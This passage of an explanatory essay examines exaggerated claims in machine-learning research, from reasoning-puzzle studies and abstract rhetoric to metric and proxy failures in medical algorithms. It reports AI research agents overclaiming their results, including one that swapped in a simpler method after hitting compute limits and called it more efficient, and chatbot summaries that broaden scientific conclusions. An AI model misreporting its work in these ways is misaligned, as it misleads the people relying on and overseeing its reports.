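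The models had to list every move, and a single wrong move made the whole answer wrong. They solved small puzzles but scored close to zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks, or 255 moves. As the puzzles neared that size, the models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that the puzzles were a narrow sample of reasoning tasks. *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the study.

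Critics soon found that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat for three people can't carry six or more pairs across under the rules, yet the study counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases in a revised version and replied that the models had already mostly failed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

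The other main objection was that the required answers were too long for the models to write. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens (word fragments). A solution for 15 disks would need about 330,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000 to 100,000. This limit explains failures above 12 or 13 disks but not those at eight, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the first mistake with eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50.

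Some models may have stopped working through the steps before running out of space. Lawrence Chan of METR re-ran part of the study for *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, described the correct method, and then gave a wrong answer. Lawsen asked several models for a program instead, and they usually wrote one that solved the puzzle with 15 disks, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. Writing a program shows that a model can produce the method, but Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test whether it could carry out the steps itself.

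Lawsen's reply, mostly written by the model Claude Opus, spread widely as a rebuttal. Its point about the boat was correct, but according to The Decoder, Lawsen later called the reply a joke full of errors and was alarmed by how many people took it seriously.

The scoring rule also makes a constant error rate per move look like a sudden collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, in 73% of attempts. It will solve the eight-disk puzzle in 8% of attempts and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 30,000. Shojaee and colleagues offer evidence that the models' errors were less regular than this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

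### What the re-runs found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both disputed puzzles. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so answer length no longer mattered, but the model still failed at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a limit of seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 when they write the whole solution at once. Long answers therefore explain only part of the original result.

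The re-run reversed the finding on River Crossing. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

A few months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system asks a model for one move at a time and repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

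pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and a lead of three votes, the system would complete all the moves about 34% of the time. A lead of four votes raises this to about 99%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so Meyerson and colleagues also discard answers with signs of trouble, such as a wrong format. The result shows that a model's error rate need not limit the system built around it, but it does not show that a model could organise such a long task alone, because people had divided the task into single moves in advance.

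Restated in the same way as the forecasting claim, the Apple result is that several reasoning models available in early 2025, working without tools, could not reliably write out the few hundred moves needed for eight disks. This is not a claim about a fundamental barrier. Chan argues that claiming such a barrier requires a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, rather than a few toy problems. In Chan's view, the claim should also address the abilities that make people optimistic about the models and explain why researchers won't overcome the limit.

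Chan also found some evidence for the sceptics. The models did much better on River Crossing with three pairs when the prompt used a more familiar name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals". This suggests they had partly memorised the solution.

### Doubtful claims in a fast-moving field

AI can progress faster than expected even when many claims about it are exaggerated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most had been too low. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

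Todd was more optimistic than most but predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

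A sceptic could have been right about every flawed paper and still have badly misjudged where the field was going. Leaked answers could have inflated the FrontierMath score, but not results on open problems, which have no known answers to leak. Revenue growth, which is not measured by tests, also beat expectations. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July.

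Not all the forecasts were too low. Todd's own prediction that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

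## Why exaggeration is rewarded and how claims change as they spread

In 2018 Lipton and Steinhardt suggested three reasons why researchers exaggerate in machine-learning papers, which they called speculation: people excuse weak arguments when the results are strong, the field has outgrown its supply of experienced reviewers, and the press and investors reward striking claims. Later studies test parts of this account.

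### Reviewers, growth and money

Conferences usually review a paper in a single round. If reviewers reject a paper with excellent scores but a poor explanation, its authors can send it unchanged to the next conference, where reviewers may miss the problem. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that reviewers therefore often accept such papers. Authors with strong scores may also feel free to add an untested explanation for them.

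Kapoor and Narayanan, writing in Normal Tech, describe a similar habit among scientists who use machine learning. When a model does badly, they assume they made a mistake and keep adjusting the model. When it does well, they tend to believe the result, although a surprisingly good score can be a sign of leakage. As a result, they fix errors that lower a score but leave in those that raise it. Some frustrated researchers told Kapoor and Narayanan that they could not publish sound work because it did not beat the inflated scores already in print. This evidence is anecdotal, but scores can be inflated this way without anyone being dishonest.

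NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and about 4,500 in 2024, according to Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*. In 2014 and 2021, the conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues reported that the 2021 committees disagreed on 23% of these papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its reviewing. The 2014 results were similar, so reviewing was already inconsistent before most of the growth and did not become noticeably more so. These experiments don't show whether reviewers have become worse at catching exaggeration, because two committees can agree on a paper and both miss an exaggerated claim.

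Promotional language is also spreading outside machine learning. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) counted uses of 139 promotional terms, such as "novel" and "outstanding", in the abstracts of 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024. The terms became more common in all 23 fields, and the rise sped up after 2023. Pressures on all scientists, such as competition for attention, probably explain part of the trend.

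Machine learning also attracts unusual amounts of money and publicity. Lipton and Steinhardt report that investors sometimes fund a start-up on the basis of a single paper, and that press coverage can attract those investors. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) argue that promises of social benefit carry especially little risk for authors. Such promises help attract money and influence, but authors usually support them only with benchmark scores, and nobody holds the authors to account if the benefit never arrives. Later authors can then cite the promise to support their own.

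### Separating style from substance

Researchers have to measure exaggeration before they can tell whether it is rewarded. They can't just count promotional words, because authors with stronger results have good reason to use stronger words. Jingyi Qiu, a doctoral student, began by asking a language model to rate how much each abstract overstated its paper. The model gave most papers two or three out of ten, according to the University of Michigan's *Measuring AI Hype*.

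Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, instead compared each abstract with other descriptions of the same work. They studied 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, between 2017 and 2025. Language models extracted each paper's methods, experiments and results, then used them to write 30 new abstracts, each in the voice of a different character, such as a sleep-deprived doctoral student or the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The 30 versions drew on the same facts and were about as long as the original, but differed in tone.

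Another model read two abstracts of the same paper at a time and chose the one that made stronger claims. Qiu and colleagues first compared the characters with one another, in 8,700 contests, to place them on a scale from cautious to promotional. They then compared each original abstract with its 30 rewritten versions. They turned the results into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena also uses. If one abstract scores one unit above another, the judging model should choose it about 73% of the time. The original abstracts scored from −4.7 to 4.5.

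The scores depend little on which characters the researchers chose. When Qiu and colleagues split the 30 characters into two groups of 15, the two groups ranked the papers similarly, with an average correlation of 0.89. The majority judgment of a group of people with computer science degrees also matched the model's in 88% of 69 comparisons. However, the score measures only how bold an abstract is, and a bold abstract may still stay within its evidence.

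### What bold wording is worth

Reviewers neither rewarded nor punished bold abstracts. The correlation between an abstract's rhetorical score and its average reviewer score was practically zero (−0.015), so authors seem to lose nothing in review by writing boldly.

Papers with stronger rhetoric received more attention after publication. Among papers with similar reviewer scores, from the same subfield and year, each extra unit of rhetorical strength was associated with about 24 more citations (standard error 6.4, plausible range 12 to 37), three more mentions in news outlets and blogs, and two or three more tweets. An extra point from reviewers was associated with about 89 more citations. Rhetorical strength and reviewer scores are measured on different scales, so the two citation figures can't be compared directly to judge how much style matters relative to quality.

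The regression also doesn't show that bold wording causes the extra citations. Qiu and colleagues did not control for the authors' fame, their employers' publicity or whether they released usable code, and any of these could be associated with both confident writing and more citations. Authors may also describe an idea more boldly because they recognise its importance before reviewers do. Reviewers' scores were unrelated to boldness, so quality that reviewers can see is an unlikely explanation, but their scores are too inconsistent to capture everything that makes a paper influential. A few extremely popular papers could also strongly affect the estimate.

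Wording alone can change what expert readers believe, at least in medicine. In 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials, with different clinicians reading different versions for the same trial. Those who read a version with a favourable slant rated the treatment 0.7 points more beneficial on a ten-point scale and were more interested in reading the full article, although they also rated the trial as less rigorous.

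### The rise after 2023

Rhetorical scores at ICLR fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. To see whether AI writing tools were responsible, Qiu and colleagues divided 2,000 abstracts from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by boldness and estimated how much of each group's text came from a language model. The estimate rose from 9.0% in the most cautious group to 20.9% in the boldest, and the correlation between boldness and estimated share across the ten groups was 0.90.

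The detection method found almost no AI text in any group of abstracts from 2017 to 2023, so it does not simply mistake bold writing for AI writing. Language models also tend to write boldly. Two-thirds of the 30 characters made stronger claims than the real authors did, although Qiu and colleagues had designed some of the characters to be cautious.

This is good evidence that AI tools contribute to the rise. Qiu and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, calling the increase "largely driven" by these tools. But authors who like bold language may be more willing to use AI. Averaging over groups of 200 papers also usually makes a correlation look much stronger than it is across individual papers.

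Rangarajan and Krishnan found a similar trend by counting words. Sensational terms in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or from about two to three in a 180-word abstract. The rate rose more slowly in arXiv preprints from other fields, and the gap widened faster after 2022. Rangarajan and Krishnan argue that the field's growth alone cannot explain the change, because those other fields grew at comparable rates. The comparison weakens that explanation but cannot identify the cause, because machine learning also differs from those fields in funding and press coverage.

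### Checking a claim against its own paper

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, which neither word counts nor Qiu's scores measure. The system takes a claim from a paper's abstract or introduction and searches the rest of the paper for relevant passages, tables and figures. It then scores the claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated) and gives a short justification.

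To train the system, James and colleagues had eight language models score more than 10,000 claims from 872 papers. The models scored each claim using the paper alone, then again with each peer review. Adding the reviews made the scoring slightly stricter, raising the score by 0.028 on average.

In a demonstration, James and colleagues reworded a claim about how a model's internal representations of sentences move during training, without changing the evidence. A version that claimed to "formally prove" that the representations converge on one point scored 0.85, because the paper contained only experiments. A version that began "Our observations suggest" and called the movement one of several processes scored 0.1.

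The human check covered only 30 claims, rated by two evaluators with doctoral-level expertise. Their agreement with the automated scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. The system does not check whether a paper's evidence is sound, so a claim that accurately repeats a score inflated by leakage would count as well supported. James and colleagues recommend using a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely, not as grounds for rejection.

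### Chatbot summaries

Many people read a summary instead of the paper, and a chatbot may have written that summary. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The study looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping the limits on whom it covers, restating a past-tense result as a present-tense fact, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

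One abstract, for example, reported that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The result held at both weekly doses tested, with or without metformin or basal insulin. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20% contained at least one of these broad forms. The summaries contained them more often, and asking the model to avoid inaccuracies usually made this worse:

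| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared chatbot summaries of the full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for other doctors. They report that the chatbots were "nearly five times more likely" to generalise broadly. That figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities, and an odds ratio can be much larger. Compared with the original abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 had an odds ratio of 39 but generalised broadly only about four and a half times as often (89% against 20%).

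Peters and Chin-Yee's own findings became broader as they spread. Utrecht University, Peters's employer, announced in *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% applies to one model with one prompt, and it measures how broad the summaries were, not how accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified a broader statement.

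The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and companies have since replaced them. Newer models mostly generalised more than older ones, but the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts in how much they generalised, so the results don't predict how current chatbots behave.

### Research agents that overclaim

More recent evidence comes from a different task, in which AI agents do research and report their own results. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same 178 requests, which scientists and other users had sent to a commercial research agent. The models were run in August 2026, and three language models judged all 1,602 attempts, reading the final answers and any files the agents had produced. The most common fault was overclaiming, which the judges recorded in 31.4% of their assessments.

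The judges often disagreed about which attempts overclaimed. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54.4% of attempts, but all three did in only 12.9%. They still agreed more often than chance would predict, since all three would have flagged only about 3% of attempts if each had flagged 31.4% at random. No human checked their judgements, and Brueckner and colleagues work for the company that sells the agent.

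Judges found overclaiming in between 6% of assessments, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 68%, for Gemini 3.6 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the judges and scored its own work too generously overall, which may have lowered its rate. Ability does not explain all of the variation. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had almost the same overall score, but Claude's rate was 33% and Luna's was 10%.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes exaggeration by AI agents that attempted four machine-learning research projects, three of which failed. In one project, the agent hit its computing limits after completing only 1% of a training run. It replaced the planned method with a simpler one and described the replacement as more efficient and in line with the latest research. In the project that succeeded, Trehan and Chopra still had to tone down the agent's optimistic claims before submitting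 the paper.

### The new materials of 2023

In November 2023, *Nature* published two papers on AI and materials. In one, Google DeepMind presented 2.2 million crystal structures predicted by its GNoME system and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. The other, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues), reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

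In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the products and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The laboratory identified its products by automatically analysing how they scattered X-rays. The predictions were based on crystals in which each element had its own place, but in real crystals similar elements often share places at random. Leeman and colleagues estimated that two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

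Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, published more data in December 2023 and stood by the results. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Szymanski and colleagues addressed the criticisms of both identification and novelty in *Author Correction*, more than two years after the original paper. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the correction upholds 36 of 40 reported successes and calls the other four inconclusive. The correction also narrows the claim of novelty to compounds new to the prediction platform, which may include compounds chemists already knew. The paper's title now says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

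The critics were therefore largely right about novelty. The correction contradicts them on identification, though it comes from the original team. Kapoor and Narayanan had called the claims "quickly debunked", quoted a statement that most of the 41 materials were misidentified, and described GNoME's predictions as "mostly junk". Cheetham and Seshadri's *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024) had been more careful, reporting "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) still listed the 2.2 million materials and the 41 compounds among the field's early successes.

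### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 others. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". The site labelled a problem "open" if Bloom did not know of a solution.

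Weil deleted the post. The mistake came from reading a website's label as a statement about all of mathematics. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged that the model had only searched the literature, but pointed out that such searches are difficult and useful.

AI soon did solve such problems, so readers who had concluded that it could not were also wrong. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less autonomously. Mathematicians found similar results in the literature but no earlier solution. According to Todd's review of AI forecasts, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Weil's claim was still false, because GPT-5 had not proved what he said it had.

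### Did 95% of company AI pilots fail?

Sceptical claims can also lose their qualifications. In summer 2025, Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *The GenAI Divide*, which stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Headlines changed this to 95% of companies' AI pilots were failing, and commentators cited it as evidence of an AI bubble.

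The report drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public projects. It found that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put a tool into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that had never run a pilot. Of those that had, one in four succeeded even by this strict standard:

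5% / 20% = 25%

On these figures, 75% of organisations that ran a pilot did not reach the standard, though the sample is too small and informal for this estimate to be reliable either. General-purpose chatbots did better, with about 40% of organisations putting them to use. Employees at more than 90% of the companies also used personal chatbot accounts for work, and a count of official pilots misses any benefit from that. The headlines made the claim worse, but the report had contributed to the misreading by treating the lack of a large measured effect as no return at all.

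### Does loose publication speed up progress?

Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts defended fast, untidy publication by comparing it to how neural networks learn. Developers could calculate each adjustment to a network from all the training data, but they usually estimate it from a small random batch. Each step is less accurate but takes so much less computation that the network learns sooner. These readers suggested that a field might likewise advance faster if researchers published rough results quickly and let others correct them.

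Defenders of looser standards can point to the 2012 AlexNet paper, which made deep learning famous. It combined several techniques without an ablation, and researchers later found some of them unnecessary. But the experiments were expensive and the results so important that waiting for an ablation might have done the field more harm than good. Defenders also worry that strict standards would discourage unusual ideas, and they cite economics, where a single paper can take years to publish.

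Lipton and Steinhardt reply that most of their standards require only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. They would rather see a good idea published without meeting the standards than not published at all. They also point out that many of the papers behind deep learning's success reported careful experiments.

The analogy is also weak because exaggerations mostly err in the same direction, so publishing more of them does not remove the bias. Random batches work because their errors point in different directions and tend to cancel out. Corrections also spread slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a finding that, after a paper fails to replicate, only 3% of the articles that cite it also cite the failed replication.

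The defence is most convincing for methods that other researchers can try immediately. Batch normalization and Adam spread because they worked, even though the explanation given for batch normalization was doubtful and the proof published with Adam was faulty. The defence is much weaker for claims that readers cannot easily check by using the method, such as claims that a compound is new or that a system will benefit society.

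### What conferences can do

Checklists are the most common remedy. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and encouraged authors to share their code. Joelle Pineau and colleagues reported that the share of accepted papers with code then rose from about half to about three-quarters. This suggests that conferences can change what authors disclose, but NeurIPS introduced the checklist and the code policy together, so their effects are hard to separate.

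The evidence that checklists restrain language is weaker. Since 2021, NeurIPS has used a checklist to ask authors whether their abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Sensational wording in NeurIPS abstracts still increased up to 2024, though it might have increased faster without the question. REFORMS and Oh's checks on state-of-the-art claims call for more specific evidence, but authors and reviewers still have to apply them honestly.

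Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask themselves whether they would have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job. Suppose one paper presents an idea that improves performance and reports two others that failed, while another paper combines all three ideas, gets the same improvement and includes no ablation. A reviewer who asks the question should prefer the first paper because readers learn more from it, even though the second looks more inventive.

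Qiu and colleagues propose showing reviewers a measure of each paper's rhetoric. Their results suggest this would have limited effect, because reviewers' scores were already unrelated to that measure. The extra attention came from people who read or shared the papers later. Rangarajan and Krishnan propose seven writing standards for NeurIPS, including a plain-language summary and limits on new acronyms. They have not yet tested these standards, most of which would make papers easier to read without checking whether the claims fit the evidence.

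Other proposals would create places to publish criticism. Lipton and Steinhardt want conferences to publish critical essays, and surveys that restate earlier work without the exaggeration. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2025 that machine-learning conferences add a track for refutations and critiques. Finding errors now does little for a researcher's career, and such a track would reward it. But if the 3% figure is typical, conferences would also need to link each refutation prominently to the paper it corrects.

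## Why a metric can fail to measure the task

Better reviewing can keep a paper's wording in line with its score, but the score may still measure the wrong thing. Accuracy counts every error equally, although a missed illness usually does more harm than a false alarm. A test may contain a much larger share of ill patients than a clinic sees. The recorded answers may be a proxy for what the hospital cares about, and the questions may cover only part of the ability the test is named after. Any of these problems can make the model with the higher score the worse choice.

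### Errors with unequal costs

Suppose two models screen the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 30 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 90% |
| Total cost if a miss costs as much as 20 false alarms | 610 | 290 |

Model A is more accurate, but model B does less than half as much harm. A program that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate, which is also higher than model B, but its harm would total 1,000.

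The general rule, with c as the cost of a miss measured in false alarms, is

cost = c × misses + false alarms

Model A's weighted error total is 30c + 10 and model B's is 10c + 90, so B's is lower whenever c is greater than 4. The hospital therefore only has to decide whether missing an ill patient is worse than four false alarms, and doesn't need an exact value for c. If a miss were worse than 86 false alarms, flagging every patient would be better than using either model.

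A and B could even be the same model with different settings. Many models output a probability p that the patient is ill, and developers choose the threshold above which the software raises an alarm. An alarm has an expected cost of 1 − p, the chance that it is false, while silence has an expected cost of c × p. If the probabilities are accurate, the software should raise an alarm when

p > 1 / (1 + c)

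When c is 20, the threshold is about 5%. Developers who maximise accuracy in effect set c to 1, which gives a threshold of 50%.

People have to choose the value of c, and patients, doctors and insurers may disagree about it. Lipton has argued that people want explanations of a model's outputs partly because its formal objective can fail to match the real consequences of using it. Developers can help by publishing the numbers of misses and false alarms, so that readers can weigh the two kinds of error themselves.

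### Illness that is rarer than in the test

When the general practice adopted the hospital's model, the share of correct alarms fell from 60% to 12% because the illness was rarer there. A formula gives this share for any test. Let s be the sensitivity, the share of ill patients the model flags, and t the specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves alone. If a share π of all patients are ill, then

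share of alarms that are correct = sπ / (sπ + (1 − t)(1 − π))

Suppose a model detects an illness with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If half the patients are ill, 90% of its positive results are correct, but if only 1% are ill, that share falls to about 8%.

Developers often put equal numbers of ill and healthy patients in a test set because they need enough ill patients to estimate sensitivity. This is reasonable as long as they don't present the 90% from that test set as the share of alarms that will be correct in a clinic. The model can still be useful if only 8% of its alarms in the clinic are correct. A flagged patient is about eight times as likely to be ill as the average patient, which may justify a cheap second test.

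A rarer illness can also reverse the choice between models A and B. If only 10 of 1,000 patients are ill and the error rates stay the same, model A misses 6 and raises about 10 false alarms, while model B misses 2 and raises about 94. If a miss is still 20 times as bad as a false alarm, A's errors do as much harm as about 130 false alarms, and B's as much as about 134. Model B becomes the better choice only when a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 4 times.

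All of this assumes that the error rates stay the same in a new setting. They may change, for instance, if patients come to a general practice earlier than to a hospital and so have milder symptoms.

### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

For many tasks, nobody has recorded the outcome that matters, so developers train and test the model on a proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such case, which affected millions of patients.

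Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of these tools at one hospital. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care in the next. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

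Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all of them insured, with their later costs and health between 2013 and 2015. The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. In symbols,

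E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, White]

E[illnesses | score, Black] > E[illnesses | score, White]

Black patients received less care than white patients with the same illnesses. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes. Whatever the reason, a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

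The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded after the software had made its predictions, so no real model could match it exactly.

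A more practical experiment trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, which is the outcome each model learns to predict. The table shows what the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores accounted for:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
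| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The first model is the best of the three when judged by costs but the worst when judged by illnesses. Changing the label also nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health within each score band.

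The number of chronic illnesses is a proxy too. Hospitals want to help the patients who will benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs, but some very ill patients may gain little from extra appointments. Doctors also have to diagnose an illness before it enters the records, so the count may miss illnesses in people with poor access to care.

### What followed the study

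Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. With the rest of the model unchanged, a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

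In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group to stop using the software sold by its Optum division unless it could show that the software did not discriminate. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that the study had found the model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but hospitals were using the predictions to decide who needed care. Senator Ron Wyden's office announced letters asking two federal agencies and five large health care companies what they were doing about such bias (*Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*).

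A 2024 federal rule bans discrimination through software that supports decisions about patient care. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025) reports that health care providers had until May 2025 to comply. The rule (*Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, Code of Federal Regulations) also requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. That duty depends on the inputs, but the bias in the 2019 study came from the label. Providers would have no duty under the rule to identify a biased tool that used none of the listed inputs, though the general ban would still apply.

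### Why more data can make a proxy worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding an input can make a model worse when the label is a proxy, although developers usually expect extra inputs to help or at least do no harm. Courts, for example, want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but the available data record only arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, and one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there was more likely to lead to an arrest, but is also more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes the neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better and may predict crime worse.

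Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that leaving an input out of a model can reduce the average squared error on the true outcome. This happens when the model's prediction is linear in that input and, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the input raises the expected value of the proxy but lowers that of the true outcome, or the reverse.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 available inputs and one with 128, leaving out past spending, age, sex and race. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it also selected more Black patients. Developers can rarely run this check, because they use a proxy when they lack data on the true outcome.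 Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people, or testing the model under a range of plausible assumptions about that outcome.

A small sample may also be enough to compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool called AEquity used data from 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of the three labels in the health-cost case. Such a tool can only compare labels that somebody has already recorded.

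Reports on self-driving cars often rely on proxies measured under different conditions. California required companies to report how often their test cars' automated driving was disengaged. A company that tests on quiet roads will report few disengagements even if its software is poor. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about crash counts, which rise with the distance driven. Twenty crashes in 10 million miles is a lower rate than five in 1 million. Even crash rates are comparable only if the cars drove on similar roads in similar conditions.

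### Jumps created by the metric

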